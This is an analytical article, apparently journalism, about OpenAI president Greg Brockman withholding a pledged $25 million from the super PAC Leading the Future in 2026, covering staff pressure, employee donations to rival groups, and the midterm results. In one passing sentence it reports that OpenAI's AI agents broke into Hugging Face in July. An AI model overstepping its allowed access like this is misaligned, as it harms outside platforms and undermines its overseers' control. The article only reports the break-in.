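OpenAI had just assured its staff that it was separate from LTF, and some of them, including Wolfe and Jain, had repeated this publicly under their own names. Now a man who ran part of the operation seemed to contradict it. If he was right, those employees had vouched for something false, which is probably why this article got a response when earlier ones hadn't.

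Transformer reported that Leamer wrote his text message on May 3, four weeks before OpenAI's post, so he wasn't trying to embarrass the company over the post. (Obsolete dates the message to June, but Transformer received it and is the better source.) He also had no obvious reason to invent a funder. In a later message he called the donors "corporate funders," which sounds more like companies than a married couple.

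But OpenAI and LTF both issued flat denials. A false denial would have been risky, because a single leaked bank record could disprove it and OpenAI was having some trouble with leaks.

The most likely explanation is still that Leamer wrote "OpenAI" when he meant Brockman. His count of four doesn't settle the question, since press reports had named at least five backers of LTF, counting the Brockmans as one. The public filings don't settle it either, because the nonprofit may have had its own donors and, as Axios noted, doesn't have to name them.

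OpenAI's spokesperson ruled out donations and, less convincingly, said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had "been involved with" Build American AI. According to Transformer, Lehane had also advised on creating the nonprofit. The denial can be true only if Lehane's advice didn't extend to the nonprofit or if he gave it as a private person. An employee comparing the two accounts might reasonably have wanted to know which explanation was correct.

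Leamer had also written that the funders "all have a say," and Transformer offers some indirect evidence on this. Shortly after OpenAI endorsed SB 315, Build American AI endorsed it too, and LTF publicly supported the RAISE Act. The American Innovators Network, another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, opposed both. LTF and its nonprofit therefore seemed to be moving away from Andreessen Horowitz, one major funder, and toward OpenAI, the company of another.

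LTF's support for the Illinois bill and the RAISE Act may reflect OpenAI's influence, but a simpler explanation is that LTF gave up little by supporting them and looked reasonable for doing so. The Illinois bill had already passed the legislature, and the RAISE Act was already law. LTF kept funding candidates who opposed strict regulation, so if OpenAI did have a say, it changed LTF's statements but not its spending.

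Michael Page, a former OpenAI lawyer, went further. He said that, as he understood it, LTF would not exist in its current form without Lehane, and Lehane could shut it down in that form if he wanted to. Page invited corrections, and Lovely observes that nobody offered one. That proves little, because companies don't usually correct their former lawyers on social media. Lehane told *Wired* that he had not given LTF feedback since its launch. Still, Lovely fairly asks whether Lehane or Brockman ever told LTF to stop the tactics that OpenAI was criticizing, because a donor who has given $25 million and is due to give as much again can expect LTF to listen.

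### What Brockman promised

Brockman wrote that he felt "terrible about the fact that LTF keeps reflecting on the company" and that it had become "so much of a distraction for people here." He introduced this regret with "I also want to say," so he had evidently made another point first. He then said that the couple had given $25 million "so far" and had "no plans to donate more at this time."

Brockman expressed regret about the effect on OpenAI. He did not write that LTF had behaved badly, or that he was sorry he had given it money. The employees had told management that LTF was hurting the company, and he agreed. His message offered nothing to anyone who objected to LTF because it was fighting safety laws.

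Brockman made a concession when he admitted that LTF "keeps reflecting on the company." OpenAI had maintained since the launch that the donation was a private matter. Brockman now accepted that, whatever the legal position, other people didn't see it that way and weren't going to.

The sentence about money is more careful than the apology. It describes what the couple intended on June 11, so they could give more later without having lied. "At this time" makes this explicit, and "so far" also suggests it. Brockman could have promised just as briefly that they would give LTF nothing more before the election.

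He also didn't mention the $50 million, or the second payment that LTF had told the *Times* to expect by the end of March. So staff couldn't tell from this sentence whether he had made his decision that week or in the spring, or had never felt bound by LTF's figure. The sentence does imply that by June 11 Brockman no longer planned to make the second payment, at least for the moment, because someone who still meant to honor a $25 million pledge would have a plan to donate.

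Brockman also didn't mention other recipients in the message. The Brockmans could have given to Build American AI without anyone having to publish their names, or made another gift to MAGA Inc., the pro-Trump super PAC. He didn't offer to ask for the first $25 million back, so LTF could keep spending it, with Bores's primary twelve days away.

Later accounts made Brockman's message sound firmer than it was. الإمارات اليوم reported that he announced he was backing out of the transfer, and Stan wrote that the couple had pulled out. Both reasonably describe what happened to the payment, which had not been made when the second quarter ended on June 30. But in June, Brockman had told only his colleagues, and only about his current plans. With almost five months left before the midterms, he could still have sent LTF the other $25 million without breaking his word.

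## June to August 2026: employees fund the other side

On June 18, a week after Brockman told staff he had no plans to give LTF more money, two Democratic operatives launched the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC to fight LTF. By mid-July, seven OpenAI employees had given it more than $215,000. Since well before the June thread, some of their colleagues had been giving to candidates who wanted stricter AI laws.

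### The Guardrails Alliance

*Guardrails Alliance* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix started the group with money from tech workers, labor unions and parents. It backs candidates who favor tighter safety rules for companies building the most advanced AI. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that the group also aims to support workers' rights and fight what the group considers attempts by AI billionaires to buy elections.

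At launch, the group had about $5 million available and hoped to raise $15 million for the 2026 elections, according to the *New York Times* figures that Constantin cites. But it reported receiving only $741,777.63 by June 30. The other $4 million or so may have been pledges or money held outside the super PAC. LTF's announced totals also exceeded its reported receipts, by a larger amount.

Even $5 million would have been small next to the $75.8 million LTF had received by June 30, which was about a hundred times what Guardrails had received. LTF gave $10 million each to its affiliates Think Big and American Mission that quarter and still had $31 million in the bank, compared with just under $400,000 for Guardrails.

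Guardrails' first contest was the New York primary, five days after the launch. It spent nearly $300,000 supporting Alex Bores, according to *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, an analysis by Pho and Waldron (2026) for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Outside groups spent about $19 million for Bores in all, so Guardrails can't have made much difference to the result.

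Guardrails Alliance's autumn campaign was larger and aimed more directly at LTF. Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*, reported in October that the group would spend $1.2 million on online and streaming ads against three LTF-backed House candidates. They were two Republicans, Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and a sitting Democrat, Jimmy Gomez of California. Guardrails must have raised much more over the summer, or collected on its pledges, to afford this.

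### The July donations

*Wired* first reported the employees' gifts on July 15. Two days later, Fearn (2026) set out the main findings in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who has worked on reducing AI's harms to society, gave $200,000. Three other researchers, Gabriel Wu, Julie Steele and Jason Wolfe, gave $5,000 each. Guardrails said at least three more current employees would appear in its later reports. The four named gifts total $215,000, so the other three either gave very little or gave money that the published total leaves out.

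Cerón Uribe therefore supplied about 93% of the $215,000. Fearn's headline is still accurate, because several employees did pay to oppose their president's super PAC.

He told *Wired* that four years of safety research could go to waste if no regulation came of it to make private companies answer for what they do. Guardrails was standing up to Brockman and other tech billionaires, he said, which made the choice to give "easy." This is the most direct evidence linking any of the gifts to Brockman.

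Wolfe had publicly welcomed OpenAI's June 1 statement that LTF didn't speak for the company. In data ending in June, Pho and Waldron found only two OpenAI donors to Guardrails, who together gave $205,000. Those figures match the gifts from Cerón Uribe and Wu, so Wolfe and Steele probably gave in the first half of July. If so, neither the statement nor Brockman's message had satisfied them, which isn't surprising given how little Brockman had promised.

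Guardrails, a group of tech workers opposed to the influence of rich donors, depended on Cerón Uribe, an engineer, almost as heavily as LTF depended on the Brockmans. His $200,000 was 27% of the money the group had received by June 30, and the couple's $25 million was 33% of LTF's receipts.

### Gifts to Bores, Wiener and Rutinel

Cerón Uribe had already given $200,000 to Dream NYC, a super PAC that spent about $2.48 million supporting Bores. In its report to the FEC, Dream NYC dated the gift April 23. The gift was a quarter of the $801,500 the committee raised between April 1 and June 3. Most of the rest came from Daniel Ziegler, a researcher at Anthropic, who gave $500,000 in May.

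Other employees gave directly to candidates' campaigns. Political professionals call this "hard money." The candidate decides how to spend it, whereas a super PAC has to guess what would help. Unlike donations to super PACs, hard money is also capped by law. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* gives the limit as $3,500 per election, or $7,000 for a candidate who runs in both a primary and a general election.

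According to a Transformer analysis cited by Fearn, people who listed OpenAI as their employer gave about $220,000 directly to three candidates for Congress: Bores, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel. Wiener, who was running in San Francisco, had led the effort to pass SB 53, California's AI safety law. OpenAI's leaders had publicly opposed his earlier, tougher bill, SB 1047.

Cerón Uribe gave $7,000 each to Bores and Rutinel, and Fearn lists $14,000 from him to Wiener. That is twice the usual limit, so it may include a duplicate entry or money the campaign had to return. Including the full $14,000, his gifts to the two super PACs and three candidates total $428,000.

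The main gifts from OpenAI staff, leaving out the Brockmans, were these:

| Recipient | Amount | Donors | When they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails Alliance | over $215,000 | 7 | $205,000 by June 30, the rest probably in July |
| Dream NYC | $200,000 | 1 | April 23 |
| Public First | $5,000 | 1 | June 13 |
| Wiener's campaign | $93,000 | 17 | by June 30 |
| Bores's campaign | $86,000 | 16 | by June 30 |

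The Public First gift comes from that committee's own report to the FEC. The campaign figures come from Mission Local.

### Mission Local's comparison with Anthropic

Pho and Waldron totaled the donations that employees of each company made, using federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026. They found that 45 Anthropic employees had given Bores $254,000 and 34 had given Wiener about $200,000. About a third as many OpenAI employees had given to Bores, and half as many to Wiener.

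OpenAI donors to Bores gave an average of about $5,400, and Anthropic donors gave about $5,600. Anthropic's total was higher mainly because it had more donors. The comparison is useful because contributions to a campaign are capped, so one rich donor can't inflate the total as he could a super PAC's.

Super PAC donations were far more lopsided. Five Anthropic employees gave Public First a combined $2.2 million, on top of $1 million from their chief executive, Dario Amodei. Four of the five gave between June 8 and June 11, while OpenAI's staff were still arguing on Slack. OpenAI's staff gave Public First $5,000 in the same quarter.

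Mission Local concluded that Anthropic's workers and executives were in "lockstep" while OpenAI's giving was split. That is right about the donors, but the article's headline goes too far by generalizing to OpenAI workers. The sixteen or seventeen donors are a tiny part of a company with thousands of employees, and many of them gave to both candidates.

The totals are also approximate, though the errors would not change the overall picture. The FEC lists individual donors only once their gifts add up to $200, so small donors are missing. The listed employer is sometimes wrong. Transformer found $17,500 in donations from a person listed at OpenAI who had left for Anthropic in 2024. Mission Local's graphic appears to give a smaller sum for Wiener than its text does.

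It is also a guess that every donor was thinking about AI. Wiener was running in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and some of the 17 may have been voters who liked his views on other subjects. The donations to Bores are stronger evidence that AI was the motive, because a researcher in San Francisco has few obvious reasons to spend thousands of dollars on a Democratic primary in Manhattan other than the candidate's AI law and LTF's campaign against him.

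### What a donation proves

In the June thread, 24 employees added an "agree" reaction to a warning about aggressive politics. This took a second, and only colleagues could see it. Donors to Guardrails are probably sincere, because they give up money and their names, employers and job titles go into a public filing that Brockman, a reporter or a future boss can look up.

The strength of their conviction is harder to judge, because AI researchers are rich by ordinary standards. Transformer reports that pay at AI companies is often in the high hundreds of thousands of dollars and occasionally in the millions. For someone earning $1 million a year, $5,000 is half a percent of income. But Cerón Uribe's $428,000 would be a serious sacrifice for almost anyone.

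The risk to the donors' careers may also be smaller than it looks. Zhao Li, who studies corporate politics at New York University, told Mission Local that the donors were a "subset of workers" with strong opinions, money and presumably job security. Sneha Revanur, the president of the AI policy group Encode, told Inc., which published Fearn's article, that the gifts suggested employees felt able to oppose their leaders openly. Both could be right, since employees who are hard to replace risk less by speaking openly. OpenAI referred Mission Local to its June 1 statement that employees who donate speak for themselves.

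An early version of the tracker that Transformer compiles from the filings credited OpenAI with $12.6 million in "employee donations," of which $12.5 million was Greg Brockman's own gift to LTF. Eleven other employees had given about $103,000 to Bores and Wiener. Nearly all the money therefore went to LTF, although eleven of the twelve donors had given to the other side. Donations from so few people are little evidence of what the rest of the company thought.

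A count of donors is a biased measure of staff opinion. An employee who agreed with LTF had almost no reason to send it $5,000, because it already had tens of millions and OpenAI's president was funding it, while one who disagreed could see that Guardrails and Bores needed the money. So we'd expect most of the small donors to be LTF's opponents even if the staff were evenly divided. Safety staff, who are the most likely to favor safety laws, also seem to be overrepresented. Transformer noted that many of the largest OpenAI donors appeared to work on AI safety.

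### Which gifts came before June 11

Brockman told staff on June 11 that he had no plans to give more. The *Wired* story, the seven Guardrails donors and Mission Local's totals became public in July, so he couldn't have been reacting to that news. Fearn doesn't date Cerón Uribe's and Wu's gifts to Guardrails, so they might have donated before June 11. But the group hadn't launched by then, and the gifts could have influenced Brockman only if he knew about them.

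Cerón Uribe gave to Dream NYC seven weeks before Brockman's message, but the committee filed the report disclosing the gift at 5:16 p.m. on June 11, the day Brockman posted. The filing is very unlikely to have prompted his message. He may have heard about the gift from colleagues, though there is no evidence of that.

The direct donations are a more plausible influence. In late May, before the thread began, Transformer reported that OpenAI employees had made 162 donations worth more than $300,000 to federal campaigns. That is well above what Mission Local later found for Bores and Wiener together, so much of it must have gone to other candidates. Still, anyone at OpenAI who read the article would have learned that some safety researchers were donating to help elect legislators who had written AI safety laws. Brockman could have known by June that some of his staff disagreed with LTF strongly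 enough to spend money over it. Lovely's account of the thread does not mention anyone raising the donations.

### $215,000 against $25 million

The employees' gifts to Guardrails were 0.9% of what the Brockmans had given LTF. With Dream NYC, Public First and the $220,000 for the three candidates, the total is about $640,000, or 2.6% of what the Brockmans had given. Cerón Uribe gave two-thirds of the $640,000.

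Donating was thus a weak way for employees to offset their president's money. Complaining to him was potentially much more effective, because the unpaid half of his pledge was about 39 times as large as all their donations. If the complaints made Brockman just three percentage points more likely to withhold the second $25 million, they would have cost LTF $750,000 on average, more than all these donors gave to the other side.

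The comparison slightly overstates the effect of the complaints, because a dollar mattered less to LTF than to its opponents. LTF had $31 million on hand at the end of June even without the second payment. More than a quarter of Guardrails' money came from Cerón Uribe.

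## September 30 to October 2, 2026: the reports and the competing explanations

Brockman's internal message of June 11 did not become public until Wednesday, September 30, five weeks before the midterm elections, when *The New York Times* reported it. Until then Brockman had said nothing in public about dropping the second payment.

LTF's public FEC reports for the first half of 2026 listed no new gift from the Brockmans, but they didn't show whether the couple had changed their minds or were just slow. The second-quarter report was especially weak evidence of a change of mind, because LTF took in only about $300,000 from all sources between April and June. Andreessen and Horowitz can't have given anything large in those months either, and there is no sign that they had stopped supporting the PAC. A reporter needed a document or a willing source to learn that the Brockmans had made a decision.

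### The three reports

*Times* reporters Theodore Schleifer and Mike Isaac obtained Brockman's Slack message. Their paper already had LTF's February statement about the second payment, which showed that Brockman had given $25 million less than LTF had said to expect. Without that statement, he would have looked like a donor who had given $25 million and thought that was enough.

LTF and a representative for the Brockmans both declined to comment to the *Times*, Stan reports, so neither explained the decision. They also didn't dispute that the message was real or that the $50 million figure was right, which makes the message and the figure a little more credible.

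*The Wall Street Journal* had its own story out by the next day, written by Maxwell Zeff and Laura J. Nelson. Zeff had interviewed both Brockman and Lehane for *Wired* earlier in the year, according to Obsolete. The *Journal* added the employees' criticism of the donation and Brockman's remark, in a May interview, that he didn't agree with all of LTF's spending decisions. That remark is useful because Brockman made it under his own name, months before the press could ask him about a reversal.

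Lovely's Semafor article appeared at 6 p.m. on Friday, October 2. He had a whole set of messages from the June thread, so readers could see for the first time what Brockman had been answering.

Lovely had been asking about LTF for some time. On September 9 he sent OpenAI questions, which it didn't answer. The next day he argued in the newsletter Obsolete that at least some employees believed the company's claims of distance from the super PAC. He mentioned neither the June thread nor Brockman's decision to stop giving. Three weeks later he reported that employees had made Brockman back down. Both accounts can be true of a company with thousands of staff, but presumably he hadn't seen the messages when he wrote the newsletter, or couldn't use them yet.

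By the time he published them, the idea of a staff victory was already in print. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), published that morning, described a small group of elite researchers with extraordinary influence inside the leading AI companies. It gave Brockman's scrapped donation as an example and noted that some researchers had openly criticized LTF. It clearly implied, but did not state, that the criticism had caused the decision.

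### Who explains it, and how

Semafor's headline, that employees "forced" Brockman to back down, is the strongest claim anyone has made. "Forced" ordinarily means that he would otherwise have paid and that his staff left him no tolerable way to do it.

Before he published the messages, Lovely already believed that AI researchers had influence over their companies. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI was fairly open about it. Lovely's explanation in Obsolete was that hiding the attack would have turned the company's own employees against it. He may well be right about both cases, but a reporter who already holds this theory is likely to see the June thread as confirmation of it.

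An unnamed person familiar with the decision gave the press a milder account, saying that staff pressure was one factor and that Brockman's own doubts had begun with LTF's campaign against Alex Bores. "Familiar with the decision" could describe a close adviser or a colleague who once discussed it with him. The account is favorable to Brockman, because a president who reconsidered for his own reasons looks better than one whose staff pushed him around, and is less likely to face the same tactic again. But the source conceded that staff pressure mattered, and someone who only wanted to protect Brockman's pride would probably have left that out.

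The *Times* interpreted the withheld donation as a sign of sensitivity to a public backlash against AI. By the fall, according to Yildirim, AI and data centers had become a major issue for candidates in both parties, and some Republicans had broken with Trump to ask for stricter rules. LTF's name had become "almost poisonous," in her words, so a company whose president funded it could expect to face some of the public's anger.

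The Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that some OpenAI employees had funded, credited pressure from inside and outside the company. It had an interest in this explanation because it was raising money to fight LTF, and donors like to hear that pressure works. It may also have known more than most outsiders, since its donors at OpenAI could have told it what was happening there. But Stan reports only the group's conclusion, with no evidence for it.

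Another explanation, which none of these people gave, is that Brockman's second payment would have helped elect opponents of the kind of law his own company supported. OpenAI had come out in favor of strong state safety laws in May and June.

People close to the companies gave Curi a similar account of the industry as a whole. They told her that executives had adapted to the political backlash and to closer scrutiny of safety incidents. Some regulation looked inevitable, so the companies now focused on getting rules they could accept. If Brockman agreed, giving LTF another $25 million would have been a poor use of money, whatever his staff thought of it.

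### The dates

Three things need explaining: why the Brockmans hadn't paid by March 31, why Brockman told staff on June 11 that he had no plans to give more, and why he didn't change his mind over the summer. An explanation can account well for one of these and poorly for another.

| Explanation | No payment by March 31 | The message of June 11 | No change of mind over the summer |
|---|---|---|---|
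| Staff pressure | Possible, but only through early complaints | Strong fit | Good fit |
| Doubts about the Bores campaign | Good fit | Fits the decision but not the timing | Partial fit |
| Public backlash | Partial fit | Weak fit | Strong fit |
| OpenAI's change of policy | Too late | Good fit | Good fit |

#### March 31

The May meeting with Lehane and the June thread, which began 62 days after the deadline, both came too late to have caused the Brockmans to miss it. The other concerns in Transformer's June article dated from "recent weeks," so they probably also came after the deadline. Staff pressure can explain the missed payment only if Brockman had heard earlier criticism and cared about it.

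Doubts about the Bores campaign fit the timing much better. LTF had been running advertisements against him since December, so a donor who disliked them had plenty of time to reconsider before March. But in February LTF still told the *Times* to expect the money. Perhaps Brockman's doubts grew slowly, or he hadn't mentioned them to LTF. Donors who are losing enthusiasm for a group often delay payment before they refuse.

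The public backlash was also growing in those months. But in February Brockman told *Wired* he was giving more money because the public was turning against AI. If the backlash explains the missed payment, he must within a few weeks have started seeing the same trend as a reason to give less. That is possible, because a poll about AI in general is easier to ignore than people outside OpenAI's office telling everyone to delete its product.

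The Brockmans may also have just been late with the payment in March and changed their minds only in June. In that case, the employees had more influence than it appears from the dates.

#### June 11

Yildirim quotes a sentence from Brockman's message that Stan leaves out. After expressing regret about LTF and before the statement about money, Brockman wrote, "I've been thinking hard about how to turn the ship on it." This is the best available clue to when he made up his mind. People don't usually describe an hour's thought this way, so he probably made up his mind before reading that day's Transformer article, in which the head of Build American AI named OpenAI as a funder.

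It is less clear whether he was trying to turn around the damage to OpenAI's reputation, his colleagues' unhappiness, or LTF's behavior. The last would be the most interesting, because it would mean he hoped to influence the super PAC.

Brockman could have posted at any point after the thread began on June 1, and Kwon practically invited him to on June 2 by refusing to speak for him. He waited until about an hour after the Transformer article came up. The most natural reading is that he already doubted he would pay, and a new embarrassment made him say so. If so, employees clearly influenced the announcement, but it is uncertain how much they influenced the decision.

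Brockman also told only his colleagues. A public statement might have pleased the boycotters and helped with the congressional offices that thought LTF spoke for OpenAI. Instead, he let everyone outside the company keep believing that LTF could expect another $25 million. That would be strange if he was mainly worried about public opinion, but it makes sense if he wanted to calm employees on Slack. However, a public break twelve days before the Bores primary would have embarrassed LTF and its other big donors, and he may have wanted to avoid that whatever his reason for stopping.

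The explanation based on doubts about the Bores campaign has a different problem. The June passage that Stan and Yildirim quote doesn't mention Bores or any LTF decision that Brockman disliked, though some of his readers detested that campaign and would have welcomed hearing that he disliked it too. On May 28, and in the months before, he had been defending the donation as his own business. He may still have felt some loyalty to the people running LTF, or he may have mentioned his doubts earlier in the message. His remark in the May interview is decent evidence that he had doubts before the thread began. It doesn't show that they were strong enough to stop a payment, since many donors complain about how a group spends their money and still give it more.

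It would help to know what bothered Brockman about the campaign. He might have thought it unfair to spend millions attacking someone for writing a safety law. He might also have thought the campaign was going badly, since by May Bores looked like a front-runner and the attacks were making him famous. Better tactics could win back a donor with the second concern.

Suppose that on June 1 there was already an even chance that the Brockmans would never make the second payment. By removing the remaining chance that they would, the thread could have cost LTF at most $12.5 million on average. "Forced" would be too strong a word for that effect, but the loss would still be about twenty times as much as all the money that employees are known to have given to LTF's opponents and the candidates they favored. The even chance is a guess, and someone who takes the March deadline less seriously would put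 the expected loss higher.

#### The summer

On June 11 Brockman had written "at this time," which left him room to change his mind. Over the next three months he had more and more reasons not to. In July OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and Politico called LTF "the Death Star" of the AI political universe. In September, Yildirim reports, about a hundred Democratic campaign staffers signed an open letter urging party leaders to refuse LTF's money. The same month, Lehane told reporters that OpenAI was backing two bipartisan bills to require independent audits of AI companies.

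None of this could have caused the message Brockman wrote in June. The coverage can obscure this because the news came out during an argument about AI safety that had barely started when he wrote. Gizmodo put "After intense backlash" under the headline of Yildirim's article, but most of the backlash the article describes came after June 11. The *Times* could still be right about Brockman's motive, since there was also a backlash in the spring, but it was smaller, and much of it was about his gift to President Trump's super PAC rather than LTF.

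Similarly, the Guardrails Alliance's own activities can't have been part of the pressure that led to Brockman's June decision, because the group launched a week after his message. They may have helped keep him from reversing it.

### How much the leaked messages can show

Someone with access to OpenAI's Slack chose what to give to reporters. People who leak a thread about a super PAC they dislike have no reason to include posts that defend Brockman or say he should be free to spend his money as he likes. There may have been no such posts, but readers can't judge from Lovely's article how one-sided the discussion was.

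Brockman's message reached the public in pieces, and Stan's and Yildirim's quotations from it differ. The employees' posts are even harder to assess because Lovely paraphrased them. A paraphrase can blur the difference between "Researchers might leave over this" and "I will leave over this," which would put very different amounts of pressure on an executive.

The warning that researchers might go to Anthropic drew 24 "agree" reactions. By comparison, Korbak, Wang and Balesni report in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 OpenAI employees signed the Pacing the Frontier petition, one of several open letters that staff at the big AI companies signed in 2026. The number of reactions is about 6% of the number of signatures. The comparison is a little unfair, because petitions are widely known, while a post in a long thread reaches only whoever happens to be reading it. Still, the petition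 shows that OpenAI's staff could protest in the hundreds, and nothing published shows them doing so over LTF.

Who objected may also matter more than how many did. According to Curi, competition for talent had pushed pay packages for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told her that AI chief executives have to prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep such people. If so, a complaint from five of these researchers would worry Brockman more than a petition from five hundred of their colleagues. Nobody has published the names of the 24, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them had such leverage.

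A source close to the Trump administration gave some independent support for the view that researchers had influence at OpenAI. The source, who plainly wasn't trying to flatter the researchers, complained to Curi that they had "neutered" the company and that it was no longer a leader in driving policy. But the complaint was about OpenAI's policy positions, and the company disputed even that. A spokesperson told Curi that OpenAI had a lot of internal debate, but that its positions ultimately depended on "what we're seeing in our own technology." OpenAI has always treated Brockman's donations as a private matter, so staff pressure might affect the company's policy without affecting his donations, or the other way round.

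As other outlets repeated the story, its claims became stronger. الإمارات اليوم called the affair a successful rebellion, and its headline said Brockman gave in for fear of losing talent to Anthropic. An employee had predicted that loss in the thread, but in the passages the press has quoted, Brockman wrote about a distraction and the company's reputation. The Arabic article also left out his own doubts, so it presented only one of the explanations.

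On October 1, the day between the *Times* report and Semafor's, OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The three deny leaking to the press and wrote that the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. Neither they nor Curi connects the firings to the LTF messages. But the firings made these accounts harder to corroborate, because any employee who could have told a reporter what else was in the June thread now had a good reason to keep quiet.

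### Whether anyone left over the super PAC

Employees' warnings about departures may have persuaded Brockman to withhold the second $25 million, but no researcher seems to have said publicly that they left because of LTF.

David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied OpenAI's major launches, resigned around the time the LTF story broke, after three and a half years at the company. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) summarizes his essay in *The Atlantic*. He objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving its guardrails. He argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable.

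Jacob Coxon is a better example in one respect, because he was a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, but he became known for leaving Anthropic on September 8 with a warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He attacked Anthropic's own safety practices, according to Curi, and several colleagues still there endorsed his concerns. An OpenAI researcher thinking of moving for reasons of conscience might have found Anthropic less attractive after that.

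Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, had also left by September. While at the company, he had defended the distinction between it and the super PAC's campaign. He wrote that he knew of no relationship between OpenAI as a company and Bores, and that he didn't expect to convince his critic that the distinction was meaningful. Michael Page, the former OpenAI lawyer who blamed Lehane for LTF's existence, made that charge after leaving and didn't present it as his reason for going.

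The lack of public departures is only mild evidence against the employees' warning. Many people leave a job without announcing why, and a researcher who quits for several reasons will probably emphasize the danger of AI rather than a colleague's political donations. Brockman also responded to the warning within ten days. Someone close to leaving over LTF in early June had less reason to go after June 11, especially if they took "no plans to donate more" at face value.

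## October to December 2026: what changed at the super PAC and for OpenAI's staff

LTF ended the midterm campaign with just over $20 million in the bank, according to a *Wired* figure cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The Brockmans' second $25 million would have more than doubled that balance, but LTF already had much more money than it chose to spend.

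### What LTF did without the second payment

LTF spent about $10 million on general election races, most of it on safe seats, which was less than seemed likely in the summer. Its network had put $23.5 million into dozens of races by late June, KERA News (2026) reported, and in July Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) suggested that the biggest spending might still lie ahead. By October 26 LTF had spent only $7.4 million on general election races and had $34 million across its network, according to Sledge's analysis of FEC records, cited in Sataua's *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026).

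The Brockmans therefore withheld two and a half times what LTF spent on the whole general election. If a lack of money had limited LTF's spending, it would presumably have nearly emptied its account by November 3.

LTF and its rival network, Public First, probably both cut back for some reason other than Brockman's missing payment. Public First hadn't lost a $25 million donor, yet it cut back even more sharply than LTF. It had spent nothing on general election races until late October and only $1.1 million by the 26th, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026). LTF might still have been saving because Brockman had stopped giving, since a committee that can no longer count on one of its three main sources of money has a reason to keep some for 2028. In that case, the missing payment did reduce its advertising.

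The most likely reason is that voters disliked AI money. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told him the companies had underestimated how much the public despised the data center buildout. In a poll of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew was backed by an AI super PAC. The Guardrails Alliance, which campaigns against LTF, paid for the poll, so the exact number deserves some suspicion. But it is hard to attribute the election day results to a pollster's wording, since voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

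According to Stan, Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. If AI money had become a liability, another $25 million might even have hurt LTF's candidates.

A spokesperson for Public First told Sledge that LTF's "biggest backers are walking away," but Brockman is the only large backer known to have done so.

The withheld payment makes more difference to LTF's total receipts, which came out about a quarter lower than they would have been with it.

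In April, Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The super PAC's own filings showed a little over half of that. The difference may include the Brockmans' second payment, which was two weeks overdue by then.

There is no sign that the couple have given LTF anything since June. The day after the election, Sataua, citing FEC filings, still put their total at $25 million. A gift in the last weeks of the campaign would appear only in a later filing, and one to Build American AI might never appear.

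It is also hard to see exactly what the first $25 million bought. Bot Mutiny reports that LTF's two affiliates paid most of their bills this year through newly created Delaware companies. The Republican affiliate, American Mission, paid $17.4 million to one of them, Summit Ridge Media Group, and the Democratic one, Think Big, paid $21.3 million to another, Lantern Production Consultants. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, complained to the FEC in May that the arrangement hides which consultants and advertisers did the work. LTF says its tactics are legal. The FEC can't rule on the complaint because it has too few commissioners for a quorum.

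This matters for the dispute at OpenAI because Build American AI had blamed outside vendors for its fake accounts on X. Paying bills through a shell company makes it harder for a group's donors, and for employees who object to those donors, to find out who carried out the group's tactics.

### The results

These are the competitive general election races in which LTF's side had the most at stake:

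| Race | LTF's candidate | Spending for that candidate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (R) | $4.8 million | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana's 1st District | Aaron Flint (R) | $590,000 | Conceded, trailing 45.7% to 51.5% |
| North Carolina's 1st District | Laurie Buckhout (R) | $509,000, in her primary | Conceded, trailing about 46.8% to 50.1% |
| Florida's 25th District | Jared Moskowitz (D) | $260,000 | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |

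The North Carolina spending comes from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, and the rest from Sataua. The Graham total includes money from Building the Future, a super PAC that promotes data centers. White gives a lower figure for the AI money behind her, about $4.1 million. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, attacked her over the support, calling her "Data Center Darline." The morning after the vote, White still considered two more district races too close to call, one in Arizona, where LTF had backed Jay Feely, and one in California, where it had backed Jimmy Gomez.

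On these figures, about 96% of LTF's money went to losing candidates, partly because it was a bad year for Republicans. Three of the four candidates were Republicans, and Democrats won control of Congress, as Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. Public First's Republicans mostly lost too, including Moskowitz's opponent in Florida, on whom it spent more than $850,000.

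LTF also did better than the competitive races suggest, because it spent most of its general election money elsewhere. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) describes how crypto PACs spread fairly small sums across races their candidates were going to win anyway, to reward loyalty and improve their win rate. LTF's spending on safe seats looks similar. Legislators in those seats may still be grateful for the money, and gaining votes in Congress matters more to LTF than winning upsets.

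The employees who had funded the other side had one clear success when Manny Rutinel, one of the three congressional candidates they had donated to directly, unseated the Republican Gabe Evans in Colorado. Their donations were a small part of the effort, since Public First had spent $600,000 against Evans and a super PAC funded by Chris Larsen had spent $977,000 on Rutinel's primary.

### The safety accord and the first $25 million

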